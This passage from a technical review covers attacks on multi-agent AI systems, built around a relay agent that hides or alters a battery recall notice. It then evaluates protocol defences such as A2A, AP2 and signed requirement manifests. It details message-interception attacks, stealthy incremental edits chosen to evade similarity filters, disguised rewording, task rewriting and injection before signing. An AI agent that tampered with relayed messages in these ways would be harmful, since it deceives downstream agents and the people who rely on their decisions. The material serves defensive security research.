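| Added function (MBPP programming tasks), Camel | 98.5% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 73.1% |
| Refusal on physics questions, AutoGen | 90.1% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 70.8% |
| Refusal on physics questions, Camel | 99.3% | 85.7% | 97.1% | 79.4% |

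Across the datasets, success ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%. The chain did worst in every row of this table, probably because the last agent receives messages only from the one before it. The inspector, relay and purchasing agent form this kind of chain.

Wrong answers were harder to induce than added functions. The added function left the requested program working, so the other agents had little reason to object, but a wrong answer contradicts reasoning they can check themselves. Similarly, a purchasing agent that has heard of the recall from another source may reject the claim that it never happened, but accept the added sentence "The manufacturer confirmed the repair this morning."

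The refusal figures provide little information about dropped disclosures. If the relay replied that it could not help, the purchasing agent would at least know that something had failed, but it gets no such signal when a relay silently drops a notice.

### What makes interception more effective

The attacker succeeded most often when it intercepted messages close to the final decision. On biology questions in AutoGen's complete network, it forced a wrong answer 95.3% of the time when the victim was the last of the three speakers, compared with 43.9% when the victim was the second. In the tree, the rate was 67.4% when the victim was a parent and 40.7% when it was a child. A purchasing agent acts on incoming messages without further discussion, so those messages are an especially valuable target.

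More persuasive attacks also succeeded more often. He and colleagues wrote attacker prompts at three levels of persuasiveness, with more claimed expertise, better arguments and firmer demands at each level. On the same biology questions, the attack success rate in the complete network rose from 13.6% at the lowest level to 43.9% at the highest. This suggests that many of the victim agents evaluated what they read and were swayed by confident arguments.

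The researchers then attacked two existing systems that imitate software companies. In MetaGPT, the attacks succeeded 75.7% to 100% of the time, whichever agent's messages they intercepted. In ChatDev, attacks through the chief executive or the chief product officer never succeeded, while those through the chief technology officer or the programmer succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time. The researchers attribute the failures to ChatDev's rules, which set a goal and a required output for each phase of the work. The required outputs probably did help. The two unaffected roles also take no part in coding, but neither does MetaGPT's product manager, and attacks through that role succeeded at least 90% of the time.

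### Small edits that build up

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is harder to notice than persuasive messages. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and can watch the agents over several rounds. An attack model picks an overall goal that suits the task and breaks it into small steps. In each round, it chooses one agent and one edit, or leaves the messages unchanged.

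To train the attack model, the researchers searched through many sequences of edits in simulated systems and had GPT-4o score their effects. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring edits. This raised its success rate on a set of complex group tasks from 31.9% to 90.2%. The attack model had only 8 billion parameters, while the agents it attacked had 70 billion.

In an example using a physics question, the attack altered quantitative relationships in the agents' messages for two rounds, then made no changes in the third to reduce the risk of detection. The earlier changes were already part of the discussion, and the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

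A similar attack on the battery lot might alter two figures. Suppose the inspector reports that a cell reached 64 degrees, and the manufacturer's agent separately states that the recall covers any lot with a cell above 60. If the attacker only lowers the reading to 62, or only raises the limit to 63, the lot is still under recall. If it does both, the reading falls below the limit, and the purchasing agent correctly concludes from the false figures that the lot may ship.

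Yan and colleagues also describe four ways to disguise an edit. In the battery case, they might produce messages like these:

| Disguise | What the purchasing agent reads | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Softer words | "There is a recall notice for this batch. It should wait until the manufacturer confirms the repair." | A prohibition became advice |
| A respectable reason | "To free up storage, the batch can move to the buyer's site, where the manufacturer will confirm the repair." | Shipment now comes before the repair is confirmed |
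| The sender's own style | "This batch is under recall. It must not ship until the seller confirms the repair." | The seller replaced the manufacturer |
| A suggestion | "Before shipping, it may be worth asking the manufacturer about the repair." | The condition became optional |

The third message is the most dangerous because it keeps the original's stop status and tone but lets the party with the most to gain from the sale lift the hold.

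The researchers measured stealth by having another language model judge whether each message fitted its sender, was relevant to the task and contained anything malicious or unusual. A higher stealth score means the attack escaped detection more often. The ranges below cover six sets of tasks and three patterns of connection.

| Attack | Success | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits over several rounds | 71.8–95.3% | 67.5–82.6 |
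| Agent-in-the-middle, specific wrong output | 47.6–81.8% | 29.6–48.5 |
| Messages with a planted error | 16.6–36.5% | 61.7–76.9 |

The planted errors were about as hard to notice as the small edits but seldom changed the outcome. The small edits changed it more often, which supports the idea that timing and accumulation matter. But the comparison somewhat overstates how effective the small edits were, because the attack model chose its own goal for each task and succeeded if it reached that goal, while the agent-in-the-middle attack had to produce an output fixed in advance.

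Better models in the attacked system also reduced the attack's success, and by more than Yan and colleagues suggest when they call the drops marginal. On knowledge questions with the agents in a chain, success fell from 81.6% with Llama 3.1 to 63.7% with GPT-4o. All the models involved are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current ones would respond.

### Why similarity filters miss the edits

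An obvious defence is to compare the message that arrives with the one that was sent, and block it if they differ too much. Such filters often represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

Yan and colleagues built this check into the attack itself. The attack model sends an edited message only if it passes two tests:

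- The subject, predicate and object of the edited message must resemble those of the original, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80.
- The message as a whole must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 to the original.

A filter that uses the same measures as the attacker, with the same or looser thresholds, will pass every edit because the attacker has already discarded those that would fail.

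Averaging the scores for subject, predicate and object allows a large change in one of them. If the subject and object stay identical, each scores 1, and the predicate can fall to 0.4 before the average drops below 0.80. An attacker could keep "this batch" and "the buyer" and change only the predicate that links them. The test on the whole message limits such changes less in longer messages, because one altered word or digit probably moves a long notice's embedding very little.

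A stricter threshold would catch some of these edits, but it would also block honest relays. The filter would block a good one-paragraph summary of a forty-page report but pass a full copy in which "manufacturer" had been changed to "seller", because the copy looks much more like the original. The filter also needs the original for comparison, which the purchasing agent does not have.

The similarity limits have little effect on the attack's success rate. Removing the limit on subject, predicate and object raised success by at most 4.5 percentage points and slightly lowered it on the complex group tasks, where the stealth score also dropped from 78.6 to 53.6. The model that inspected the messages judged each one without comparing it to an original. The experiment shows that the edits often look normal to a reader without the original, but their ability to pass a similarity filter follows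 from how the attack selects them.

### A hostile relay among honest agents

The most recent of these experiments is also the closest to a relay chain. Laws and colleagues used HiddenBench, a set of tasks that splits the necessary information among several agents so that none can solve the task alone. The agents passed each task from one to the next, together with the list of completed work. The researchers ran 20 tasks five times each with teams of four agents, and in each attacked run they made one randomly chosen agent hostile.

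They tested five ways to produce a wrong answer. The table gives a battery version of each, with the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | What the relay would do in the battery case | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | Tell the buyer that the lot is clear | 100% | 100% |
| Delegated falsification | Have an honest agent tell the buyer so | 86% | 91% |
| Intermediate falsification | Pass on a false finding: "The repair is complete" | 46% | 86% |
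| Task rewriting | Change the buyer's order from "a lot that may ship" to "the cheapest lot" | 100% | 100% |
| Tampering with the record of completed work | Delete the inspection entry or insert a false confirmation | 43% | 56% |

The rates in the table cover only runs that the same model had solved without an attacker and in which the task reached the hostile agent. Without an attacker, gpt-6.1-sol solved 91 of 100 runs, and the task reached the hostile agent in about 70% of those 91. Intermediate falsification therefore spoiled roughly a third of the 91 runs, and task rewriting about 69%. The higher rates in the table are the relevant ones for a recall notice that can reach the buyer only through one relay.

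The Qwen figures are less reliable. That model solved only 38 of 100 runs without an attacker, so some of the attacked runs might have failed on a second try even without the attack. The figures also rest on few runs, about 21 for intermediate falsification.

With gpt-6.1-sol, false intermediate findings and altered records failed more often than they succeeded. Laws and colleagues explain that these attacks work only if the false content survives into the final answer. In HiddenBench, the honest agents hold true information that can contradict it. A purchasing agent that hears about the lot from only one relay has no other account to check, so attacks on a recall notice could well succeed more often. The researchers also designed a signed record and an auditor to expose such behaviour, but they measured these rates on a system with neither.

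Task rewriting can make a disclosure ineffective without changing its text. Suppose the recall notice arrives intact, but the relay has told the purchasing agent that the buyer wants the cheapest lot and will handle any repairs. The agent may read and understand the notice but decide that it does not affect the order. A check of the notice alone would not detect the change to the task.

In delegated falsification, a hostile agent hides behind an honest one. This sometimes fails because the honest agent recognises the falsehood and gives the correct answer.

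Laws and colleagues also tested ways a hostile agent could waste time, which matters for a disclosure with a deadline. An agent that always passed the task to the least capable peer made runs with gpt-6.1-sol take 2.7 times as long. One that kept sending the task out and demanding it back made them take 2.4 times as long, with 12.3 times as many hops. A normal run lasted about 45 seconds, so the attacks added a minute or so. That delay would rarely matter for a warehouse that ships once a day, but it could matter for an agent that places orders within seconds. A relay that held the notice until the lorry had left would do more damage.

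Each of these runs had only one hostile agent, and Laws and colleagues assume that hostile agents do not work together. That assumption may fail in an open network, where one operator can register several agents under different names. If two of them told the purchasing agent that the manufacturer had confirmed the repair, their agreement would look like independent evidence.

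## What current agent protocols protect between hops

The inspection agent, the relay and the purchasing agent could well be communicating over A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and describes integrations with Google, Microsoft and AWS platforms. The project has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). A2A protects a message well on a single connection between two agents, but it does very little to protect a disclosure that has to pass through a relay.

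In an A2A exchange, a client makes a request and a server does the work. The request usually opens a task, and the server returns the result as an artifact, such as a document or structured data. In the battery case, the purchasing agent asks the relay whether the lot may ship, and the relay asks the inspection agent. The inspection agent returns the recall notice to the relay as the result of one task, and the relay returns its summary to the purchasing agent as the result of another.

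Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* distinguishes requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should") and options ("may"). Several of the protections that would help the buyer are only recommended or optional.

### The card that introduces the relay

Before it sends anything, the purchasing agent fetches the relay's agent card, a public file that lists the relay's name, skills, web address and login requirements. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, explains that an attacker who substitutes a card can redirect requests to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks.

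*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two such attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the web address. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or example prompts, which the client's language model reads.

A2A uses a digital signature to protect the card. The server puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and no spare spaces, because two programs may otherwise write the same card as different bytes. It leaves out the signature field and signs the rest. The client rebuilds the same form from the card it received and uses the server's public key to check the signature.

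Servers may sign their cards, and clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but neither is required. An attacker who substitutes a card can therefore omit the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will not detect the substitution. Ghumare calls an unverified card "a URL a stranger chose for you" and recommends checking signatures ahead of any other security work.

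The Linux Foundation presents signed cards as a way to verify identity cryptographically. Ghumare is rightly more cautious, noting that a signature protects a card's integrity but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The signature's header may include the web address of the key that verifies it, so an attacker could sign a false card with their own key, include that key's address, and have a valid signature. A client can avoid this by using its own list of trusted keys, which A2A permits but does not require.

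Card signatures do not help if the relay itself is compromised. A malicious operator can sign a false card, and an honest relay's card remains valid after a prompt injection.

### From the inspection agent to the relay

On the first hop, A2A mainly protects the recall notice from outsiders. Production systems must encrypt their connections, and servers must authenticate every request according to their declared login requirements. Clients should check the server's TLS certificate. If the relay skips that check, it may have an encrypted connection to an impostor. If both agents follow the rules and the recommendations, the relay can be confident that the notice came from the inspection agent's server.

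Even so, an honest relay can miss the notice, depending on how the inspection agent sends it. A2A separates artifacts, which carry results, from messages, which carry requests, questions and progress reports. A relay that loses its connection and reconnects may not receive every progress report, and the server decides which messages to keep in the task's history, so the specification forbids developers from relying on messages to deliver critical information. If an inspection agent mentions the recall only in a progress report and returns an artifact saying "inspection complete", the relay may never receive the disclosure.

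Recalls that come late are harder to handle. Suppose the inspection agent reports that the lot is sound and closes the task, and the manufacturer announces the recall two days later. The live stream of updates must close when the task ends. The inspection agent may also discard any web address that the relay registered for notifications, which it must keep only until the task is complete. To report the recall, the inspection agent would have to act as a client and open a new task with the relay, which would need to run a server that accepts such requests. A2A allows this arrangement, but developers would have to build it.

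The inspection agent may also be unable to warn the battery lot's buyer directly, because it may see only the relay's request and not know who the buyer is. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the cloud data company Eon describes moving three specialist agents behind A2A. Eon would still choose A2A, but the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it.

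### From the relay to the purchasing agent

On the second hop, TLS shows only that the answer came from the relay, so the inspection agent's words would need separate protection. Chen and colleagues report that A2A lets agents sign cards but defines no integrity fields for messages, parts or artifacts. A part is a piece of content within a message or artifact, such as text or a file. The version 1.0 field lists confirm this report. A message has identifiers, a role, parts, free-form metadata and references to other tasks, and an artifact has an identifier, a name, a description, parts and metadata. No message, part or artifact has a field for a signature or a hash.

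The role field identifies the sender only as the client or the server. When the relay writes its answer, the relay is the sender, and no standard field records that a sentence in the answer came from the inspection agent. All six failures listed at the start of this reference, from dropping the notice to inventing a confirmation, produce valid A2A answers.

| A2A 1.0 provision | Status | What it means for the recall notice |
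|---|---|---|
| Encrypt connections in production | Required | Outsiders cannot read or change the notice on either hop |
| Authenticate requests under the server's declared scheme | Required | The relay knows which client is asking |
| Check the server's TLS certificate | Recommended | The purchasing agent knows it has reached the relay's server |
| Check a signature before trusting a card | Recommended | The purchasing agent can detect a doctored card |
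| Return results as artifacts | Recommended | The notice is less likely to get lost among progress reports |
| Provide audit trails for sensitive operations | Recommended | An investigator may find a record, which the relay's operator controls |
| Sign the agent card | Optional | The purchasing agent may have no signature to check |
| Keep important messages in the task history | Optional | The relay can leave out the message that mentioned the recall |
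| Sign or hash messages, parts and artifacts | No standard field | The relay can rewrite the notice undetected |

A2A supports API keys, access tokens and mutual TLS, in which each side checks the other's certificate, but none of these login methods prevents a relay from altering a request. A key or token in the request's header identifies the caller, but it is not computed from the request's text, so it cannot reveal a change to that text. Mutual TLS protects the text, but like ordinary TLS, only as far as the relay.

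A purchasing agent can also miss a notice that the relay delivered faithfully. When a client asks for a list of its tasks, the server must leave out artifacts by default to keep the reply small. An agent that reads only the list will see a completed inspection query without the recall notice attached to it. To see the notice, the agent has to request the individual task or ask for a list that includes artifacts.

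### Asking for the original

To check the summary, the purchasing agent could request the original from the inspection agent. A2A messages can refer to related tasks by identifier, so the relay could include the inspection task's identifier. But the inspection agent must show a task only to callers permitted to see it, and the purchasing agent was not part of that task.

The refusal reveals little because A2A uses the same error for a task that does not exist and a task that the caller may not see. Ghumare recommends keeping the two cases indistinguishable so that strangers can't discover which tasks exist. This is sensible, but the purchasing agent then can't tell whether the relay invented the reference or gave a genuine one that the purchasing agent lacks permission to open. To make references useful, the inspection agent would have to know who the buyer is and grant it access in advance.

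The relay could instead attach a link to the full report, since a part may contain the address of a file. There is no standard field for the file's hash. The purchasing agent would have to check that the address belongs to the inspection agent, since the relay could link to an edited copy on its own server.

Developers can add what A2A leaves out through extensions, which place extra data in the metadata of a message or artifact. One example in the specification adds the title, address and relevant text of each source to a research summary. An extension for disclosures could carry the inspection agent's exact words and signature in the same way.

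However, a relay can decline to use an extension. If a client requests an extension that the server does not support, the server should normally ignore the request and carry on, so the purchasing agent would receive an ordinary summary. An extension therefore protects the buyer only if the purchasing agent refuses to act on answers sent without it.

### When the relay reads a database

The relay may get the recall notice from a database instead of from another agent, probably through MCP. Ghosh (2026) argues in *PCM* that MCP and A2A share the same weakness. Both can run over authenticated connections, but neither lets the receiver independently verify what the sender claims to have done.

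The purchasing agent takes no part in the MCP exchange between the relay and the database. The database replies to the relay, which then writes an A2A answer: "I checked the recall database and found nothing." The purchasing agent must rely on the relay's claim that it ran the search and found nothing. A compromised relay could lie, and an honest one could be wrong, since language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. The relay's signature on the answer would not help in either case. When Ghosh tested models of six deployed protocols on a collection of false claims, each model accepted most of the claims.

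Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) to sign a manifest for each tool call made through MCP and enter it in a public log. Each manifest records the tool, the permitted scope and the routing. In the battery case, the manifests could help show that the relay was using the real recall database and not a lookalike, but they would not show whether it passed on what it found there.

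### What a payment mandate signs

Payment protocols rely much more on signatures. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works alongside A2A, and more than 60 organisations supported it in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation. It uses signed mandates, which Ghosh describes as credentials that record who authorised a purchase, under which constraints and until when. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses similar credentials.

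Suppose the buyer signs a mandate that allows the purchasing agent to spend up to €8,000 on batteries from this seller by Friday. The purchasing agent orders the recalled lot for €7,500 on Thursday. Anyone who checks the mandate will find a genuine signature, a permitted seller, an acceptable price and a valid date. The check would have failed if the relay had raised the price to €9,000, but it succeeds because the relay only removed the recall notice, and the buyer pays for batteries that must not ship.

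According to Chen and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Louck and colleagues found that AP2's signatures bind the transaction but not the decision that led to it. Text in a product description could steer an agent into filling a cart that the user never intended, and the resulting signatures were all valid. Aviv and colleagues, also in 2026, identified 48 threats to the protocol and noted that it does not protect the inputs an agent reads before anyone signs a mandate.

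A relay's summary is such an input. A stronger signature scheme would not address either finding, because neither is a flaw in the cryptography. AP2 can prove that the buyer authorised a purchase, but not that the buyer or the purchasing agent knew about the recall.

Louck and colleagues also propose a defence, A-VIP, that uses code to check links between the user's intent and the transaction. Chen and colleagues report that it raised no false alarms on attacks that leave structural traces. That is encouraging for altered prices or substituted products, but less relevant to a dropped recall, which may leave no trace in the order because the seller, price, quantity and even the lot number all match what the purchasing agent intended.

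The buyer could add the missing condition, "only lots with no open recall," to the mandate. Someone would then have to check it when the agent places the order. The condition adds no protection if the checker relies on the relay for the lot's recall status, but it helps if the checker asks the manufacturer, because the buyer then no longer depends on the relay for that fact.

### What a delegation chain proves

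Delegation credentials instead show whether an agent is entitled to act for someone else. Chen and colleagues describe two designs. South and colleagues (2025) extend OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, to AI agents. Dalugoda (2026) has the parties sign each delegation from one to the next, so the signatures form a chain.

In the battery case, the manufacturer might sign a credential allowing a service company to confirm repairs on a particular lot. The service company might then sign a second credential letting its own agent do so until the end of the month. A purchasing agent receiving that agent's confirmation would check both signatures, both scopes and the expiry date. It would also check that the second credential grants no more than the first.

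This would stop some of the attacks in the previous section. If the purchasing agent accepts a repair confirmation only with a chain that begins at the manufacturer, neither the relay nor the seller can lift the hold just by claiming the repair was done. A credential that names the lot also prevents the relay from presenting an approval for last month's batteries as an approval for these. Both protections work only if the purchasing agent knows about the hold.

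A chain does not help if the relay drops the recall. The relay may have full permission to query the inspection agent and report to the buyer, with every signature valid, and still write "Inspection complete. The lot is in stock." The chain proves that the relay was allowed to report. Chen and colleagues write that such designs sign authorisation scope, transactions or tool calls, whereas the buyer here needs the content of a report to be protected.

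The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), another agent communication protocol, recognises part of this limit. According to Ghosh, it signs requests with the sender's key and rejects repeated requests, but states that authentication alone does not imply business authority.

### Approvals that pass through a relay

A2A has a procedure for tasks that need someone's permission. The server pauses the task, marks it as requiring authorisation and must normally include a message explaining what it needs. If the client is an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the request on. Ghumare stresses that the pause grants nothing by itself, and that an agent must not assume a credential obtained for one interruption also covers later messages on the same task.

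Suppose a warehouse agent will not release the recalled batteries without the buyer's approval, and its request for approval passes through the relay. The relay writes the explanation for its own task, so the warehouse agent may write "This lot is under recall. Do you approve its release?" while the buyer reads "Please approve the release of your order."

The A2A specification recommends sending the resulting credential to the warehouse agent over a separate secure channel. If it went back through the chain, every agent in between could read it. When agents send credentials through the chain, the specification recommends binding each one to the agent that requested it, so that the relay cannot use it for something else.

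These precautions protect the approval on its way back, but not the question on its way to the buyer. The warehouse agent would receive a genuine credential that no one had stolen or altered, from a buyer who had never heard of the recall. To prevent this, the approval would have to include the exact text the buyer saw, and the warehouse agent would have to compare it with its own request before releasing the batteries.

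## Signing a disclosure at its source

If the inspection agent signs the recall notice itself, for example through an A2A extension, the purchasing agent no longer has to trust the relay to preserve its wording. But an agent can still ignore an authentic notice, so Chen and colleagues combined signatures with ordinary code that checks the receiving agents' decisions.

### From exact words to a valid signature

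An end-to-end signature on the recall notice takes five steps.

1. The inspection agent's software fixes the exact bytes. It puts the notice into a canonical form, as A2A does for agent cards.
2. It adds the lot number, an identifier for the task and a nonce, which is a number that nobody uses twice.
3. It signs all of this with the inspection agent's private key.
4. The relay forwards the notice, the added identifiers and the signature.
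5. The purchasing agent's software rebuilds the same bytes, checks the signature with a public key it already holds, and confirms that the task and nonce are the ones it expects.

Without the second step, the relay could answer today's question with a genuine message, "The lot passed inspection," that the inspection agent signed in March for other batteries.

Luo and colleagues bind messages more tightly in sign-c, a scheme for the commercial services that sit between model providers and agents. For turn *t* of session *s*, with request *q* and response *c*, the provider signs

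*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where κ puts a message into canonical form and H is a hash function. Because the signature covers the request, the relay cannot attach an honest answer to a different question. If it asked the inspection agent about a sound lot, the signed answer would not match what the purchasing agent had asked. However, this works only if the relay passes the purchasing agent's question on unchanged. A relay that writes its own question would break the match even if it were honest.

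Luo and colleagues also found that signing every byte of a response is too strict, because honest relays reorder fields and change spacing. They sign only the parts that determine what the agent does: the tool calls, with their names, arguments and order, and the reason the response ended. In their test, the software beside the agent accepted all 694 clean responses. The test covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not conversion between providers' formats. Signing and encryption added about 3 milliseconds to a response that took about 18 seconds. The scheme does not sign free prose, so the inspection agent would have to put the recall notice in a structured field.

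A relay could also remove the signature. To detect this, the agent's software must be set up in advance to expect a signature on every message from this source and to treat an unsigned message as a failure. It must also get the public key through a channel the relay does not control, such as a direct connection to the source. These measures do not help if the relay drops the whole notice.

The receiver's response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. *MemLineage* (2026), a scheme for signing what agents store in memory, discards any entry whose signature fails. That is sensible for a poisoned memory, but it would let the relay easily suppress a recall by changing one letter of the notice, since the purchasing agent would then discard it. A failed signature on a message about the lot should therefore stop the shipment until someone obtains the original.

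### Summaries, quotations and the signed original

A relay can cut passages from a signed document and keep the inspection agent's signature valid, but it cannot alter the text or replace it with a summary, even an accurate one. *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes* (Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which anyone can extract a quotation that still carries the original author's signature. The author's software splits the text into units, such as sentences, and hashes each one. It then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, forming a Merkle tree, until a single value remains, which the author signs. Someone who quotes one sentence also supplies the few hashes that the reader needs to recompute the signed value. For a forty-page report with 1,024 sentences, that is ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256.

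The reader can also see where the quoter made cuts, but not what the missing text said. If the relay quotes only "The seller may offer a refund meanwhile," the signature is valid and the purchasing agent can tell that two sentences came before it. If the units were single words, the relay could quote "It must ship" from "It must not ship until the manufacturer confirms the repair", with a valid signature and a visible gap. The inspection agent can avoid both problems by making the whole disclosure one unit, so a relay has to quote all of it or none.

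For most relays, it is simpler to send the complete signed disclosure beside the summary. The purchasing agent's software should mark which words the signature covers, because the relay can still write "The manufacturer confirmed the repair this morning" directly underneath. The software also needs a rule that the signed text prevails when the two conflict. A language model may not follow that rule reliably, but a check in code can enforce it.

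### A signed list of requirements

A signed manifest lists requirements, each with a quotation from its source and a rule that code can check. In Chen and colleagues' system, an orchestrator reads a user's request and extracts the requirements. Ordinary code then builds and signs the manifest. Two worker agents propose parts of a decision, a third agent, the merger, combines them, and code checks the result.

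Here is how the same procedure might handle the recall notice, with the inspection agent as the signer.

| Step | In the battery case |
|---|---|
| Quote | The inspection agent's model copies "It must not ship until the manufacturer confirms the repair." Code discards the item if these words do not appear in the notice. |
| Write a rule | "If *ship* is 1, *repair confirmed* must be 1." Code discards the item if the rule does not fit a small fixed grammar. |
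| Sign | Code adds the task identifier and a nonce, fixes the bytes and signs them. |
| Check on receipt | The purchasing agent's software verifies the signature. If it fails, the process stops before any model reads the manifest. |
| Check the decision | The purchasing agent proposes to ship without a confirmation. Code finds that this breaks the rule. |
| Repair once | The agent gets its answer back with the quoted requirement and tries again. |
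| Refuse | If the new answer still breaks the rule, nothing ships. |

Unlike the rules in Chen and colleagues' tasks, where the agents choose every value, the rule in the battery case depends on an outside fact, whether the manufacturer has confirmed the repair. If the code accepts the relay's report of that fact, an invented confirmation will satisfy the rule. The check is sound only if the code requires a confirmation signed by the manufacturer.

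The quotation "It must not ship" does not identify the lot, so the item should include the previous sentence or the lot number. The refund is a permission, which no decision can violate, so it has to be sent as ordinary text.

### What the signature adds and what the check adds

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 synthetic business requests about system access, payments and vendor approval. Each had three settings to choose, two mandatory requirements, some preferences and several distracting sentences, including a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. In one request, a vendor's remote access had to be off if a security review was on. The preferences conflicted with this requirement, so an agent that lost the requirement would tend to violate it.

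The experiment tested six kinds of handoff under five conditions, in 1,440 total runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model. An unsafe commit occurred when the system carried out a final decision that violated at least one original requirement. The table leaves out one condition, in which an honest relay shortened the handoff.

| Handoff | No attack | Requirement altered in transit | Worker told that the user revised it | Merger told that it is only advisory |
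|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured fields | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured fields, model checks the decision | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned manifest, code checks the decision | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest, code checks the decision | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest with requirements supplied correctly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

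Across the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with structured fields to 9.0% with signed manifests. The signature helped only when the relay altered the requirement, reducing unsafe commits from 79.2% to zero. Under the other attacks and with no attack, the unsigned manifest did just as well, so the improvement there came from checking the decision in code.

The signature stopped every alteration, as expected, because it detects any changed byte by design. The 79.2% is more informative because it shows that requirements that code can check give almost no protection against a hostile relay unless the source signs them. The relay in this attack weakened a requirement to advice, relaxed a limit, dropped a condition or removed the requirement, and it changed the rule to match, so the code enforced the attacker's version.

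The signed system stayed safe by refusing to act in 97.9% of the runs with an altered manifest. The one remaining run failed for another reason, so the system completed no tasks in these runs. A buyer would rather receive no batteries than recalled ones, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the buyer's business can stop every order by changing a single byte, unless the purchasing agent has another way to get the original manifest.

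Even with no attack, the signed system refused in 39.6% of runs and reached a correct decision in 43.8%, the same share as structured fields with no check. The manifest blocked many of Qwen3-8B's bad decisions but did not help it make better ones.

When an honest relay shortened the handoff, only 2.1% of signed manifests failed on receipt. Chen and colleagues had told that relay to keep the format, and they expect a more aggressive one to break more signatures.

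The picture changes with models that make fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 36 tasks with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, no attack: structured fields | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Unsafe, no attack: signed manifest | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Correct decision, no attack: structured fields | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Correct decision, no attack: signed manifest | 63.9% | 77.8% |
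| Unsafe, altered in transit: structured fields | 83.3% | 100% |
| Unsafe, altered in transit: unsigned manifest | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| Unsafe, altered in transit: signed manifest | 0% | 0% |

Without an attacker, the signed manifest made both models somewhat worse, because the code enforced requirements that the orchestrator had extracted incorrectly. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator also failed to produce a usable manifest for 8 of the 36 tasks. The only commercial model in the study, the low-cost GPT-5.6-luna, showed the same pattern on 12 tasks. An operator with a competent model should therefore adopt signed manifests as a defence against tampering and expect them to cause some tasks to fail.

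Chen and colleagues did not test a flagship model. The protection in transit should hold for any model, because code rejects the altered manifest before a model reads it. The drawback could well be smaller with a model that extracts requirements more accurately. But requests with two requirements and three settings are easy to turn into rules, and a real inspection report would give the model more chances to make mistakes.

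*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that signing messages and tracking where their content came from reduced injections from one agent into another by 91%. That figure covers injected instructions, so it does not show how many requirements would survive being relayed.

### Code against a model as the checker

Many agent systems already use a second model to review decisions. Chen and colleagues compared this with a check in code by giving a model checker the same manifests and proposed decisions and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Under the two attacks that used false notices, 61 first decisions violated a requirement. The code caught 78.7% of them and the model caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the model's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the code's.

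The code flags every decision that breaks a rule in the manifest, so it misses a violation only if the manifest omits the requirement or the rule is wrong. The model checker can fail for the same reasons, but it can also misjudge a decision when it has all the information it needs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model or a better prompt might close some of the gap.

Having a model check the decision does not replace the signature either, because the checker reads the requirement that the relay delivered. If the relay has altered it, the checker compares the decision with the attacker's version. When the checker's verdict decided the outcome in such cases, the system still made unsafe commits in 52.1% of runs with Qwen3-8B, 83.3% with gpt-oss-20b and 94.4% with gemma-4-12b.

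The code also uses less compute than the model checker. It runs in microseconds, though the manifest makes the prompts longer. With no attack, unsigned manifests used 22% more tokens than structured fields, and the model checker used 52% more.

### Corruption before the signature

When the researchers supplied the correct requirements themselves, Qwen3-8B made no unsafe commits under any attack. The remaining 9.0% with ordinary signed manifests therefore came from extraction, the step in which the orchestrator turns the request into a list. With no attack, the orchestrator's manifests contained 85.1% of the real requirements. Its most common error, listing a preference as mandatory, accounted for 54 of 139 items.

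An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. Chen and colleagues added one line to the text that the orchestrator read before extracting the requirements. The line withdrew the target requirement, reworded it or told the orchestrator to leave it out.

| Model | Unsafe commits with signed manifest, no attack | With injection before signing | With injection and pre-signing checks | Harmless requests the checks refused |
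|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

All 76 unsafe commits under this attack came from a corrupted manifest with a valid signature. The verbatim-quotation test did not help much because the injected line was in the text the orchestrator received, so a quotation from it was verbatim.

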